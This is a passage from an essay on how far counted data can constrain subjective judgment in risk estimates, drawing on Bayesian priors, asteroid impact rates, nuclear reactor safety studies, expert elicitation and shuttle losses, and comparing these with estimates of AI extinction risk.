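The claim about meaning also affects how a reader should interpret a finished safety analysis. Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, observes that people often treat such an analysis as a measurement of a physical property of the plant. He grants that this is useful for comparing installations, particularly against a standard, but argues that it is inconsistent with all the standard philosophical theories of probability. He suggests using the subjective theory instead and regarding the analysis as "a tool for argument".

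The difference affects what a regulator would ask. Suppose an operator calculates that a plant will suffer core damage once in 100,000 years, and the regulator's limit is once in 10,000 years. If the figure is a measurement, the plant passes by a factor of ten, and the regulator only needs to ask how accurate the measurement was. If it is the conclusion of an argument, the regulator should look for the premises that most affect the result, which might include the premise that two backup pumps fail independently. A regulator who does not believe that premise can take no reassurance from the factor of ten.

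Watson thinks that choosing experts and validating models are less of a problem on this reading. This is partly true, because nobody has to show that an expert can estimate a physical quantity accurately. But a weak premise weakens an argument under any theory of probability, so the operator still has to persuade the regulator that the expert's opinion deserves belief, which can be just as hard.

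### Equal beliefs with unequal support

The claim that every probability is a degree of belief might seem to give all estimates equal standing. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that if anyone's betting odds count as a probability, we can no longer separate "risk", which people can quantify, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. The economist Frank Knight made that distinction famous, and critics of AI extinction figures clearly want something like it.

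The subjective theory can still distinguish well-informed probabilities from poorly informed ones. Two people can assign the same probability to a coin landing heads while knowing very different amounts about the coin, so Flage and colleagues want analysts to report their background knowledge, K, beside the probability. Spiegelhalter accepts that probabilities are degrees of belief for nearly all practical purposes, but he says in his Scientific American essay that this doesn't entitle anyone to make up numbers. He writes that he would be a poor judge of probability if he were 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof.

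He also describes a medical trial from the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 hospital patients in the UK to standard care with or without the steroid dexamethasone. Among patients on ventilators, the daily risk of death was 29% lower with the steroid. The statistical analysis assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of survival. Spiegelhalter says that both assumptions were false, but the effect was so strong that a model with more realistic assumptions would have led to much the same conclusion. A doctor's confidence in the drug after the trial was a degree of belief that depended on judgments about the model, but reasonable changes to those judgments would hardly have affected it. The claim that every probability is a degree of belief cannot settle whether the same is true of risk estimates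 for reactors or AI.

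## How far counted events limit judgment

Turbine trips are common enough for plants to build up long records of them, which makes them a good test of how much counting can do. Kaplan and Garrick ask how often the turbine at one particular plant will trip. The analyst has some general knowledge of the turbine's design and manufacture and of the plant's operating procedures. There is also the plant's own record, k trips in T years of operation, and the records of similar turbines at similar plants. Bayes' theorem combines all of this into a probability curve for the plant's trip frequency φ:

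p(φ|E) = p(φ) × p(E|φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the prior, E is the evidence, and the likelihood p(E|φ) is the probability of that evidence if the true frequency were φ. Dividing by p(E) makes the total probability equal 1.

In the simpler of their two methods, the analyst builds general knowledge and the other plants' records into the prior and treats only the plant's own record as evidence, so the analyst decides how much the other plants should count. The newer method applies Bayes' theorem twice. The analyst first uses general knowledge alone as the prior and the other plants' records as evidence, to get a curve of how trip frequency varies from plant to plant. The second calculation uses this curve as the prior and the plant's own record as evidence. If the other plants all trip about equally often, the curve is narrow, and a few unusual years at this plant will hardly shift the estimate.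 If they differ widely, the plant's own record gets more weight.

The two-stage method therefore uses records to answer a question that the simpler method leaves to the analyst. But someone still has to choose a prior before any records come in, and someone has to decide which plants are similar.

### Two analysts with the same records

An invented example shows how much the starting prior matters. Suppose events occur independently at a constant average rate, so that the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The analyst describes prior beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After k events in T years, the analyst's mean estimate of the rate is

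(a + k) / (b + T)

The prior works as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *b* years. A worried analyst and a relaxed one both set *a* = 0.5, which leaves each of them very uncertain about the rate, but they choose values of *b* that put their estimates a hundredfold apart. Both then receive the same records, covering 800 plant-years (for example, 40 similar plants for 20 years each), and assume that all the plants share one rate.

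| Estimated events per plant-year | Worried analyst | Relaxed analyst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common event, before the records | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Common event, after 400 events in 800 years | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Rare event, before the records | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Rare event, after no events in 800 years | 0.00038 | 0.0000098 | 39 |

For the common event, b is 0.5 for the worried analyst and 50 for the relaxed one, so their estimates become 400.5/800.5 and 400.5/850, which differ by about 6%. For the rare event, b is 500 and 50,000, so the estimates become 0.5/1,300 and 0.5/50,800. That is about one accident per plant every 2,600 years for the worried analyst and every 100,000 years for the relaxed one. The 800 years of real data far outweigh an imagined record of 50 years but add little to one of 50,000.

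Without an accident, the two estimates would come within a factor of two of each other only after 49,000 plant-years of records, which a fleet of 400 plants would take more than 120 years to accumulate. One accident in the 800 plant-years would triple both estimates, so one would still be 39 times the other.

The result also depends on the choice of a. With a = 0.05 and the same starting means, both analysts hold their views less firmly, and the gap between their estimates narrows to about sevenfold after 800 years without an event. They can't determine from a record of zero events which value of a was right.

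Kaplan and Garrick would presumably say that the two analysts started with different general knowledge, and they may be right. The difference hardly matters for turbine trips, because an analyst who started out wrong can correct the estimate from the records. But to judge the estimates for the rare accident, a reader has to find out whose general knowledge was better, and the 800 years of records are little help with that.

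Aboura (2010), in *The Inapplicability of the Concept of Subjective Probability*, writes that the prior is no issue when its effect "washes off quickly", but that with little data one seriously questions the whole approach. Switching to a frequency definition of probability doesn't help. Emblemsvåg (2008), in *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters*, argues that the frequency interpretation fails for disasters such as the possible rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres at Åknes in Norway, because they are too rare to supply the data it needs.

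A record with no accidents still puts an upper limit on the estimated rate. If each plant had an accident once in 100 years on average, the chance of 800 plant-years without one would be about 1 in 3,000, so both analysts can dismiss that rate. But the record sets no lower limit, and the analysts can disagree about how far below the upper limit the true rate lies. The same is always true of "other" scenarios that nobody has thought of, because their count is zero by definition. Human extinction also has a count of zero, but even the upper limit is doubtful in that case, since anyone alive to do the counting will find no past cases whatever the rate was. For extinction caused by advanced AI, the years before such systems existed add nothing to T.

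### Which cases count as similar

The table rests on the assumption that the 40 plants were alike. Suppose instead that a new plant has one trip in its first year, and the analyst can compare it with either of two groups. Older plants average one trip every two years, and their rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 2 and b = 4. Plants of a newer design average two trips a year, with a = 2 and b = 1. Grouping the plant with the older ones gives an estimate of 3/5, or 0.6 trips a year, while grouping it with the newer design gives 3/2, or 1.5. If the plant goes on to have 20 trips in its first 20 years, the choice of group makes little difference, because the two estimates become 0.92 and 1.05.

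Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the counts within a class do not show whether it is the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the case at hand but leaves fewer of them. An insurer can narrow its class from all drivers in a city to drivers of one age with one type of car. If it keeps narrowing, it will eventually have too few accidents to count, and its estimate will depend mostly on its prior.

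Unprecedented events are harder to estimate from past cases, though not always impossible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on "Grexit", the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left the eurozone as of 2015, so it looked unique. Tetlock points out that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. He thinks even the collapse of the USSR and the Arab Spring belong to usable reference classes.

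There is no reason to expect these classes to give the same frequency for Grexit, and Tetlock lists them without saying which to prefer. But political forecasters face many such questions, and most get an answer within a few years, so they can learn from their mistakes which comparisons tend to work. This feedback is looser than a plant's own trip record, but it serves a similar purpose.

Each reference class that people have proposed for AI extinction covers only one part of it: animal extinctions cover the extinction itself, the industrial revolution covers the social and economic effects of AI, and accidents with mass deaths cover a global AI accident. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast is only as good as the similarity between the process that would cause the event and the processes that caused the cases in the class. The proposed classes do badly on that test because they resemble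 the outcome more than its cause. For example, an animal species dying out after its habitat disappears has little in common with humans dying out after losing control of a machine, apart from the extinction itself.

These classes could still be used for single steps of a longer argument. Accident records, for example, might help estimate how often organizations ignore warnings. That seems reasonable, but the two central steps, building superintelligent AI and losing control of it, would still have no class of their own. The twelvefold spread in Freitas Groff's starting estimates came from the choice of class, and there is no equivalent of the plant's 20 years to narrow it.

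### Counting asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroid impact, but they mention only counts of small impacts. Astronomers can also count the asteroids still in orbit, so the evidence is better than the impact counts alone.

*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes a two-part calculation of how often asteroids hit Earth. Astronomers simulate the orbits of known asteroids, record how close they come to Earth, and extrapolate from the near misses to hits. This gives an average impact frequency per asteroid, which they then multiply by the estimated number of asteroids in each size range.

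*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a population model, estimates that 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) are wider than 1 km. Each has a slightly under 2 in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.6 impacts per million years, and the model's range is one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years. Objects wider than 140 m hit Earth about once every 20,000 years.

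These intervals have stayed fairly stable as methods changed. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) cites an interval of about 700,000 years for objects over 1 km, and the National Academies estimate that such intervals are uncertain by about a factor of two.

Even the count of large asteroids involves some inference. A telescope measures brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one, so astronomers also need to know how much light asteroids reflect, which they estimate from infrared observations of a sample. In *NEOMOD 3*, changing how the model handles reflectivity changes the totals by at most about 10%. The count also depends on a brightness cutoff that roughly corresponds to a size of 1 km. Revised brightness values in the catalogue cut the number of known objects above that cutoff by 49 between October 2022 and March 2023, and the ± 60 does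 not allow for further revisions of this kind.

Surveys have found only about half of the near-Earth objects over 140 m, so astronomers must estimate how many they have missed. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) averaged three published estimates of the share already discovered, ranging from 38% to 55%. They also simulated the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years and found three hits, which gave an impact frequency of 9 in 100,000 per year. One hit more or fewer would have changed that to 12 or 6. Published figures for this size range from about 1 to 50 in 100,000, but the three latest in their table lie between 4 and 9. Nugent and colleagues take the broad agreement among estimates since the 1950s as a sign that surveys have not overlooked a whole population of objects, except possibly interstellar ones.

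### Extrapolating to sizes with few examples

The number of asteroids rises steeply as size falls, but no single power law covers every size. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that about 6.5 million objects are wider than 10 m, and that below 50 m the number wider than a given diameter falls in inverse proportion to that diameter raised to a power between 2.5 and 2.8. Extending that slope to 1 km would predict between 16 and 65 asteroids of that size or larger, but telescope observations indicate about 830. The slope therefore changes at larger sizes, and only observations of larger asteroids show where.

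Small objects provide a direct check because satellites and other sensors record them exploding in the atmosphere. Those records suggest that an object wider than 10 m arrives about every 10 years. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), an earlier version of the model, gives about 17 years. *NEOMOD 3* gives about 40, four times the interval suggested by the records, and describes this discrepancy as a problem. A likely cause is that the model applies the reflectivity of larger asteroids to ones too small for the infrared survey to have measured well. The simulations in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon* (2026) also give a low rate, one impact every 55 to 60 years. Adding comets could shorten this to about 30 years, but that estimate is scaled up from a single simulated comet impact.

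The size that matters most for extinction is about 10 km, roughly that of the object that wiped out the dinosaurs. Several earlier studies expected around seven impacts of this size per billion years, but Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, got 0.8 ± 0.3. They traced the difference to the number of large asteroids and the rate at which each one hits Earth. A prominent earlier estimate assumed five near-Earth asteroids over 10 km, each with the same impact rate as a small asteroid, about 1.5 per billion years, which gives a total of 7.5. Nesvorný and Roig pointed out that, according to an infrared survey, two of the five were only a little over 8 km wide, and that one was probably an old comet. That left Ganymed and Eros, and Nesvorný and Roig's simulations suggested that even two is slightly more than the long-run average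 of 1.1. Large asteroids also leave the main belt by different routes from small ones, which halves each one's impact rate to about 0.7 per billion years and, with an average of 1.1 asteroids, gives a total of about 0.8.

Using newer simulations, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, put the figure at two to four per billion years. The twofold range comes from an assumption about how heat radiating from asteroids slowly shifts their orbits. The lower figure assumes that they drift in random directions, and the higher one that they drift toward the zones from which they can escape the asteroid belt.

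Observations can help choose between these assumptions about drift. With random drift, the model produces an average of about 6 near-Earth asteroids over 5 km, and astronomers know of 17. The model's chance of producing that many is below 1 in 100,000. With drift toward the escape zones, the chance is about 11%. Even a count as small as 17 is therefore strong evidence against random drift.

Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a hundred million per year, or ten per billion years. That is roughly twelve times Nesvorný and Roig's 0.8, a spread about as wide as Freitas Groff's. The width of a range is therefore a poor measure of how much an estimate depends on judgment. Astronomers can narrow their range with better measurements and simulations. Nesvorný and Roig, for example, took asteroid sizes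 from an infrared survey and ran new simulations of their orbits. Nobody has a comparable way to find out whether the industrial revolution is the right comparison for AI.

### From an impact to an extinction

An impact frequency alone does not give the probability of a catastrophe, let alone of extinction. Many sources treat 1 km as the size at which an impactor can cause a global catastrophe. Analysts calculate such thresholds partly from nuclear weapons tests, by working out how large an explosion would raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin agriculture worldwide. Fires, acid rain and other effects add to the damage. Nugent and colleagues note that models of these global effects are hard to validate because data are so scarce, and that researchers have to rely on past impacts, volcanic eruptions and weapons tests.

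The human response is even less certain. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed the literature and found that researchers recognize human consequences as a major uncertainty but concentrate on the physics and the environment. They omit some possibilities altogether, such as an asteroid explosion that accidentally starts a nuclear war.

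| Input to an asteroid extinction estimate | Main source |
|---|---|
| Asteroids already discovered | Counted |
| Asteroids not yet discovered | Inferred from counts, with a model of what telescopes miss |
| Sizes | Measured brightness and reflectivity, extrapolated for the smallest objects |
| Chance that a given asteroid hits Earth | Derived from physics |
| Supply of asteroids over 10 km | Physics, with a judged assumption about drift |
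| Size that causes a global catastrophe | Physics, with assumptions that nobody can test at full scale |
| Whether humanity survives | Mostly judged |

The judged inputs at the bottom of the table can affect the result more than all the inputs above them. Using the 2021 figures, impacts large enough to cause extinction are about 400 to 800 times rarer if extinction requires a 10 km asteroid rather than a 1 km one. Astronomers' estimates of impact rates differ by far less than that. So the dominance claim is false for the frequency of 1 km impacts but probably true for the probability that an asteroid causes human extinction.

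Still, the frequency of asteroid impacts limits that judgment, because asteroids cannot cause extinction more often than they hit Earth. If only objects over 1 km are dangerous enough, the probability of extinction by this route is at most about 1 in 6,400 per century, however pessimistic the analyst is about famine or war. If a 140 m object could also trigger a fatal chain of events, the ceiling is about 1 in 200. Tracking lowers these ceilings further, because astronomers can check the orbits of known asteroids one by one. *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* reports on a study that did this for objects of 1 km and larger. An analyst estimating the risk of extinction from AI has no comparable event that must happen first and whose known frequency caps the estimate.

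## Judgment in the design of engineering risk models

Reactor analysts can't estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting, as an asteroid survey counts objects that could hit Earth, because there have been too few meltdowns. Instead, they model the accident as a combination of smaller events, such as a pump failing to start or an operator closing the wrong valve. Many of these events have good records, but someone still has to decide how they occur together, which combinations to include and how far to trust the result. Some of those decisions can change the calculated probability by a factor of several hundred.

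### Failures with a shared cause

Two backup pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If q is the failure probability of one pump, then

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes and comes to 5 in 10,000. The second covers independent failures that coincide and comes to 0.9 in 10,000. The total is about 6 in 10,000, six times the figure for independent pumps. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for a plant with three pumps where a shared cause disables all three.

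| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Both of two pumps fail, per 10,000 demands | All of three pumps fail, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Each pump fails 1 time in 100 in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from β. Adding a third pump makes the system a hundred times safer if the pumps are independent, but almost no safer if β is 5%.

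An engineer could measure β, but it would take a long time. If β were 5%, 10,000 joint tests would produce about six double failures, and a plant that tests its pumps monthly would need more than 800 years to run that many tests. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants, and someone has to judge whether two failures a week apart had the same cause.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre considered common cause failures hard enough to model that it organized a test of analysts. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams worked on the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Because all ten studied the same plant, any differences in their results had to come from how they modeled it. The organizers hoped such exercises would eventually lead to consensus procedures, which implies that analysts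 did not yet have any.

A dispute about the Reactor Safety Study shows how much a risk estimate can depend on a judgment about whether parts fail independently. Operators shut down a reactor quickly by inserting control rods into the core, and the study's team needed the probability that three neighboring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, they all fail 1 time in a million. The team took the square root of the product of these two extremes, which gave 1 in a billion.

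Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The square root is correct only if the team's beliefs follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude) centered halfway between the two extremes. The reviewers saw no reason to accept either condition. With an ordinary bell curve, the answer is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher, even though the calculation uses no new facts about control rods.

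The reviewers preferred an analysis by the NRC's staff based on the one real case they had found, a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany that showed the whole rapid-shutdown system to be inoperable. From one such case in 659 reactor-years, and some assumptions about how long the fault would go unnoticed, the staff estimated a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 each time the system is needed, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The staff still had to decide that a fault discovered in a test counts as a failure, but that decision leaves much less room for disagreement than the choice between two bell curves. Where no such case exists, Lewis and colleagues prefer an upper and a lower bound to a single number, as long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

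### Scenarios left off the list

In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had designed to fail independently. Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident at an American commercial light-water reactor up to that time. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves and their only remaining source of water was a pump intended for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time. The main analysis in the Reactor Safety Study, published that October, did not identify fire as an important trigger of accidents.

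An appendix to the study did analyze the fire, and put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. Part of that calculation concerned the last four valves, which failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank of compressed air that powered them had run out. The analysts instead treated the time to failure as random, with an exponential distribution whose average was the one time they had observed, which gave a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank roughly one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

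The reviewers considered it "conceptually impossible" to make a fault tree or event tree complete in the mathematical sense. They asked instead whether the missing accident sequences could at least double the total risk, and they could not agree. American reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, and the upper limit implied by that record was less than a hundred times the study's estimated rate. Some reviewers reasoned that if the study had missed something important, early signs of it would probably have appeared. They concluded that the omissions might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. The operating record could not settle the disagreement because it gave only an upper limit on the core melt rate.

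In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a routine disturbance, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped, and the operators misread the situation and made it worse. In this case, the Reactor Safety Study had listed the right kind of accident. Lewis and colleagues had noted that the study ranked such disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, and that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

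Its frequency estimate is harder to assess. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) gives the estimate as one case of core damage per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. If American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by 1979, the chance of at least one such accident was about 5% at the upper rate and 0.5% at the lower. Three Mile Island is therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, particularly at the lower end, but one accident isn't enough to determine by how much.

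People with a stake in nuclear power had disagreed about whether the study overstated or understated the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's numbers were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), a campaign group, later objected that reactor risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. Harold Lewis, who chaired the 1978 review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that there was no reason to believe the study had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. His group considered the study's uncertainty factor of five too small but did not offer a replacement.

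Some omissions make a reactor look more dangerous than it is. The crew at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, and Lewis and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to quantify that ability. Apostolakis also says that risk models leave out the unusual measures that crews invent during accidents, as well as the effect of a bad safety culture. He adds that the models do not handle digital software failures well, or crew errors that make an accident worse.

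The "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to the scenario list covers scenarios nobody has identified, but analysts still have to estimate its probability. Kaplan and Garrick also told critics who rejected reactors because the list was incomplete that any alternative would need its own risk analysis, with a list that would be incomplete too. They are right that incompleteness alone cannot decide between two options, but one list may have larger gaps than the other. Unexpected failures have had more opportunity to show up in a technology with a century of accidents behind it than in a new one.

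Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, names incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He thinks analysts know how to do more complete assessments of nuclear plants but choose not to, often because regulations do not require them. The owner of a $10 billion plant, in his view, should want to know about land contamination, accidents that affect several reactors at once, sabotage, and how a crew would recover if roads and power lines were down. His example is the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where Unit 1 lost its ability to remove heat because people did not fully understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions. More work could fill many of these gaps, but it would help less with safety culture, which Apostolakis expects to stay out of the models for a very long time, if not forever.

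A quantitative risk analysis can improve on earlier methods even if its list of scenarios is incomplete. Apostolakis describes an analysis of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units. An earlier qualitative review had identified 313 hazard scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. The quantitative analysis found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle or crew, and that two of those 20 were not on the critical list. This is good evidence that the method helps engineers decide what to fix, but weaker evidence that its estimate of the total probability is accurate, because the total also depends on scenarios missing from both analyses.

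### Judgment about the damage

Estimating the damage, the third column of the triplets, involves similar choices. To estimate early deaths from a large release of radiation, the Reactor Safety Study needed the dose that kills half of the people exposed to it within 60 days. The best human data, from past accidents and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, are sparse. The lethal dose also depends on medical care. The study used 340 rads for people with minimal treatment, 510 with careful supportive treatment, and 1,050 with heroic measures such as bone marrow transplants.

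The team chose 510 rads because they expected the whole country's medical resources to go to the victims. Lewis and colleagues thought this likely, but noted that nobody had demonstrated such a response or even planned it well. With minimal treatment, the estimated number of early deaths would be about three times higher. Even experts who assumed supportive treatment gave values from 400 to 600 rads, a range wide enough to double or halve the estimated deaths. These factors are small compared with the factor of 500 for the control rods, because physicians could reason from cases of people who had survived or died at known doses.

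### Flaws in the argument itself

A calculation can include every scenario its authors thought of and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

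The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, so readers have to estimate the rest. Suppose the argument looks solid, and they give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

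Ord and colleagues argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. As the authors partly acknowledge, neither figure applies directly to a reactor study or an asteroid calculation, and choosing between them is another reference class problem.

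They suggest making the estimate in parts. An argument is sound if its theory is adequate (T), the model derived from the theory is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

For an asteroid on a possible collision course, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model specifies which planets' gravity to include. The calculation can fail because of an error as simple as mixing up units, which destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. If the theory, model and calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing.

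P(X|not A) is harder to estimate and can affect the answer even more. The table keeps the report's figure of 1 in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A natural choice is the reader's prior, the probability they would have given the catastrophe without the report. Two readers' priors can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, with no records to resolve the difference.

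Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a reported probability of 1 in a billion than to lower it, because practically any other value is higher. For moderate probabilities the correction hardly matters if flawed arguments are rare, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But if the argument behind a 10% estimate is as likely to be wrong as right, and the reader would assume 0.1% if it is wrong, the overall probability drops to about 5%.

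Another objection is that the problem has no solution, since any new argument might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both fail 1 time in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But if 5% of the flaws affect both arguments, perhaps because both teams relied on the same mistaken theory, the risk is about 1 in 20 million, or 50 times the original report's figure.

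The same reasoning has come up in the debate about particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of any physical argument. A judge ruling on the collider would learn more from asking how many independent arguments support its safety than from the size of the stated probability.

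### Asking specialists for numbers

Where records are missing, analysts often turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. The Reactor Safety Study used subjective probabilities in many places, and Lewis and colleagues say it could not have drawn any quantitative conclusions about failure probabilities without them.

Lewis and colleagues still defended the use of subjective probabilities. The modeling team used them for the individual steps leading to a core melt, not for the melt as a whole, and for many of these steps it could ask engineers who had experience with events of that type. Lewis and colleagues saw a danger of major errors only where there was no experience at all, such as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to identify such cases clearly and to treat any result that depended on them with extra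 caution.

This defense therefore depends on engineers' experience with the steps. Splitting an accident into ten steps helps if engineers have seen eight of them happen. If they have seen none, they must guess the probability of every step, although each guess may be easier to discuss than a single guess about the whole accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, relied on specialists more openly. Panels of experts gave probability distributions for quantities that neither tests nor computer models could settle, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail during a severe accident. Because the results would influence its policy on severe accidents, the commission had a committee of American and foreign experts review the study in 1989. Analysts of earthquake risk similarly ask panels of seismologists where and how often large earthquakes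 could start, and how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. These judgments matter most in regions with few recorded earthquakes.

Singpurwalla has several recommendations for handling the answers. Analysts should question each expert more than once to check that the probabilities are coherent, and adjust for known biases. They should consult several experts and combine the answers in a way that allows for correlation between them. Then they should check how much the final result changes with different priors and different rules of combination. Where hard data exist, he would also run a frequentist analysis as a check on the Bayesian one. (Methods for scoring experts on questions with known answers are a subject for the next section.)

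Correlated errors reduce the benefit of consulting several experts, just as correlated failures reduce the benefit of installing several pumps. Suppose ten experts estimate a failure rate, and each is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale reduces the typical error to a factor of about two. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they trained in the same departments and read the same papers, the typical error is still more than a factor of five. The ten experts then provide slightly less information than two independent ones. An analyst cannot tell from the experts' agreement alone how much of it comes from a shared mistake.

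### Shuttle estimates and the flight record

The Space Shuttle is one of the few systems used often enough to check earlier estimates of their risk of disaster. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. According to Apostolakis, critics cite old studies with failure probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 flights. An early quantitative risk assessment put the probability between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76, with 90% confidence.

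| Estimated chance of losing the vehicle on a flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 230 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 in 76 | 1.8 | 53% |

The flight record completely discredits the lowest estimate. It fits the top of the later range best but doesn't exclude the bottom. That range is a good result for the method, although the analysts worked after *Challenger* and so already knew about one of the two losses. Comparing the estimates with the full record also assumes that all the flights were alike, but NASA redesigned parts of the vehicle after each accident.

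Apostolakis doubts that the old studies went through the kind of peer review that risk assessments now receive. He also thinks the estimates should be judged by how NASA used them, not by their accuracy. He says NASA did "very little, if anything" with them, because its traditional safety requirements stayed in place. In his view, responsible organizations never base a decision on a risk model alone, and experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. This is sensible advice for people who run a plant or a launch pad and can test a part or add a backup, but it is less useful to someone who has only the estimated probability.

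*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to defend risk estimates for AI. Like people who estimate AI risk, the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on, and probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and taken from experts' qualitative assessments. The paper correctly concludes that the two cases differ in degree, but the difference is large. Before the disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times with the same type of booster. Engineers could inspect the boosters after they came back, and later flights showed which estimates had been absurd.

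### An opponent who adapts

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment for bioterrorism, built as a large event tree that depended heavily on probabilities from experts. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed it in 2008 in a report subtitled *A Call for Change*. Singpurwalla, who wrote an appendix to that report, accepts experts' probabilities for terrorist attacks but objects to the tree. Ordinary fault trees and event trees treat nature as the only opponent, but terrorists choose where to attack and, unlike nature, can respond to what the defender does.

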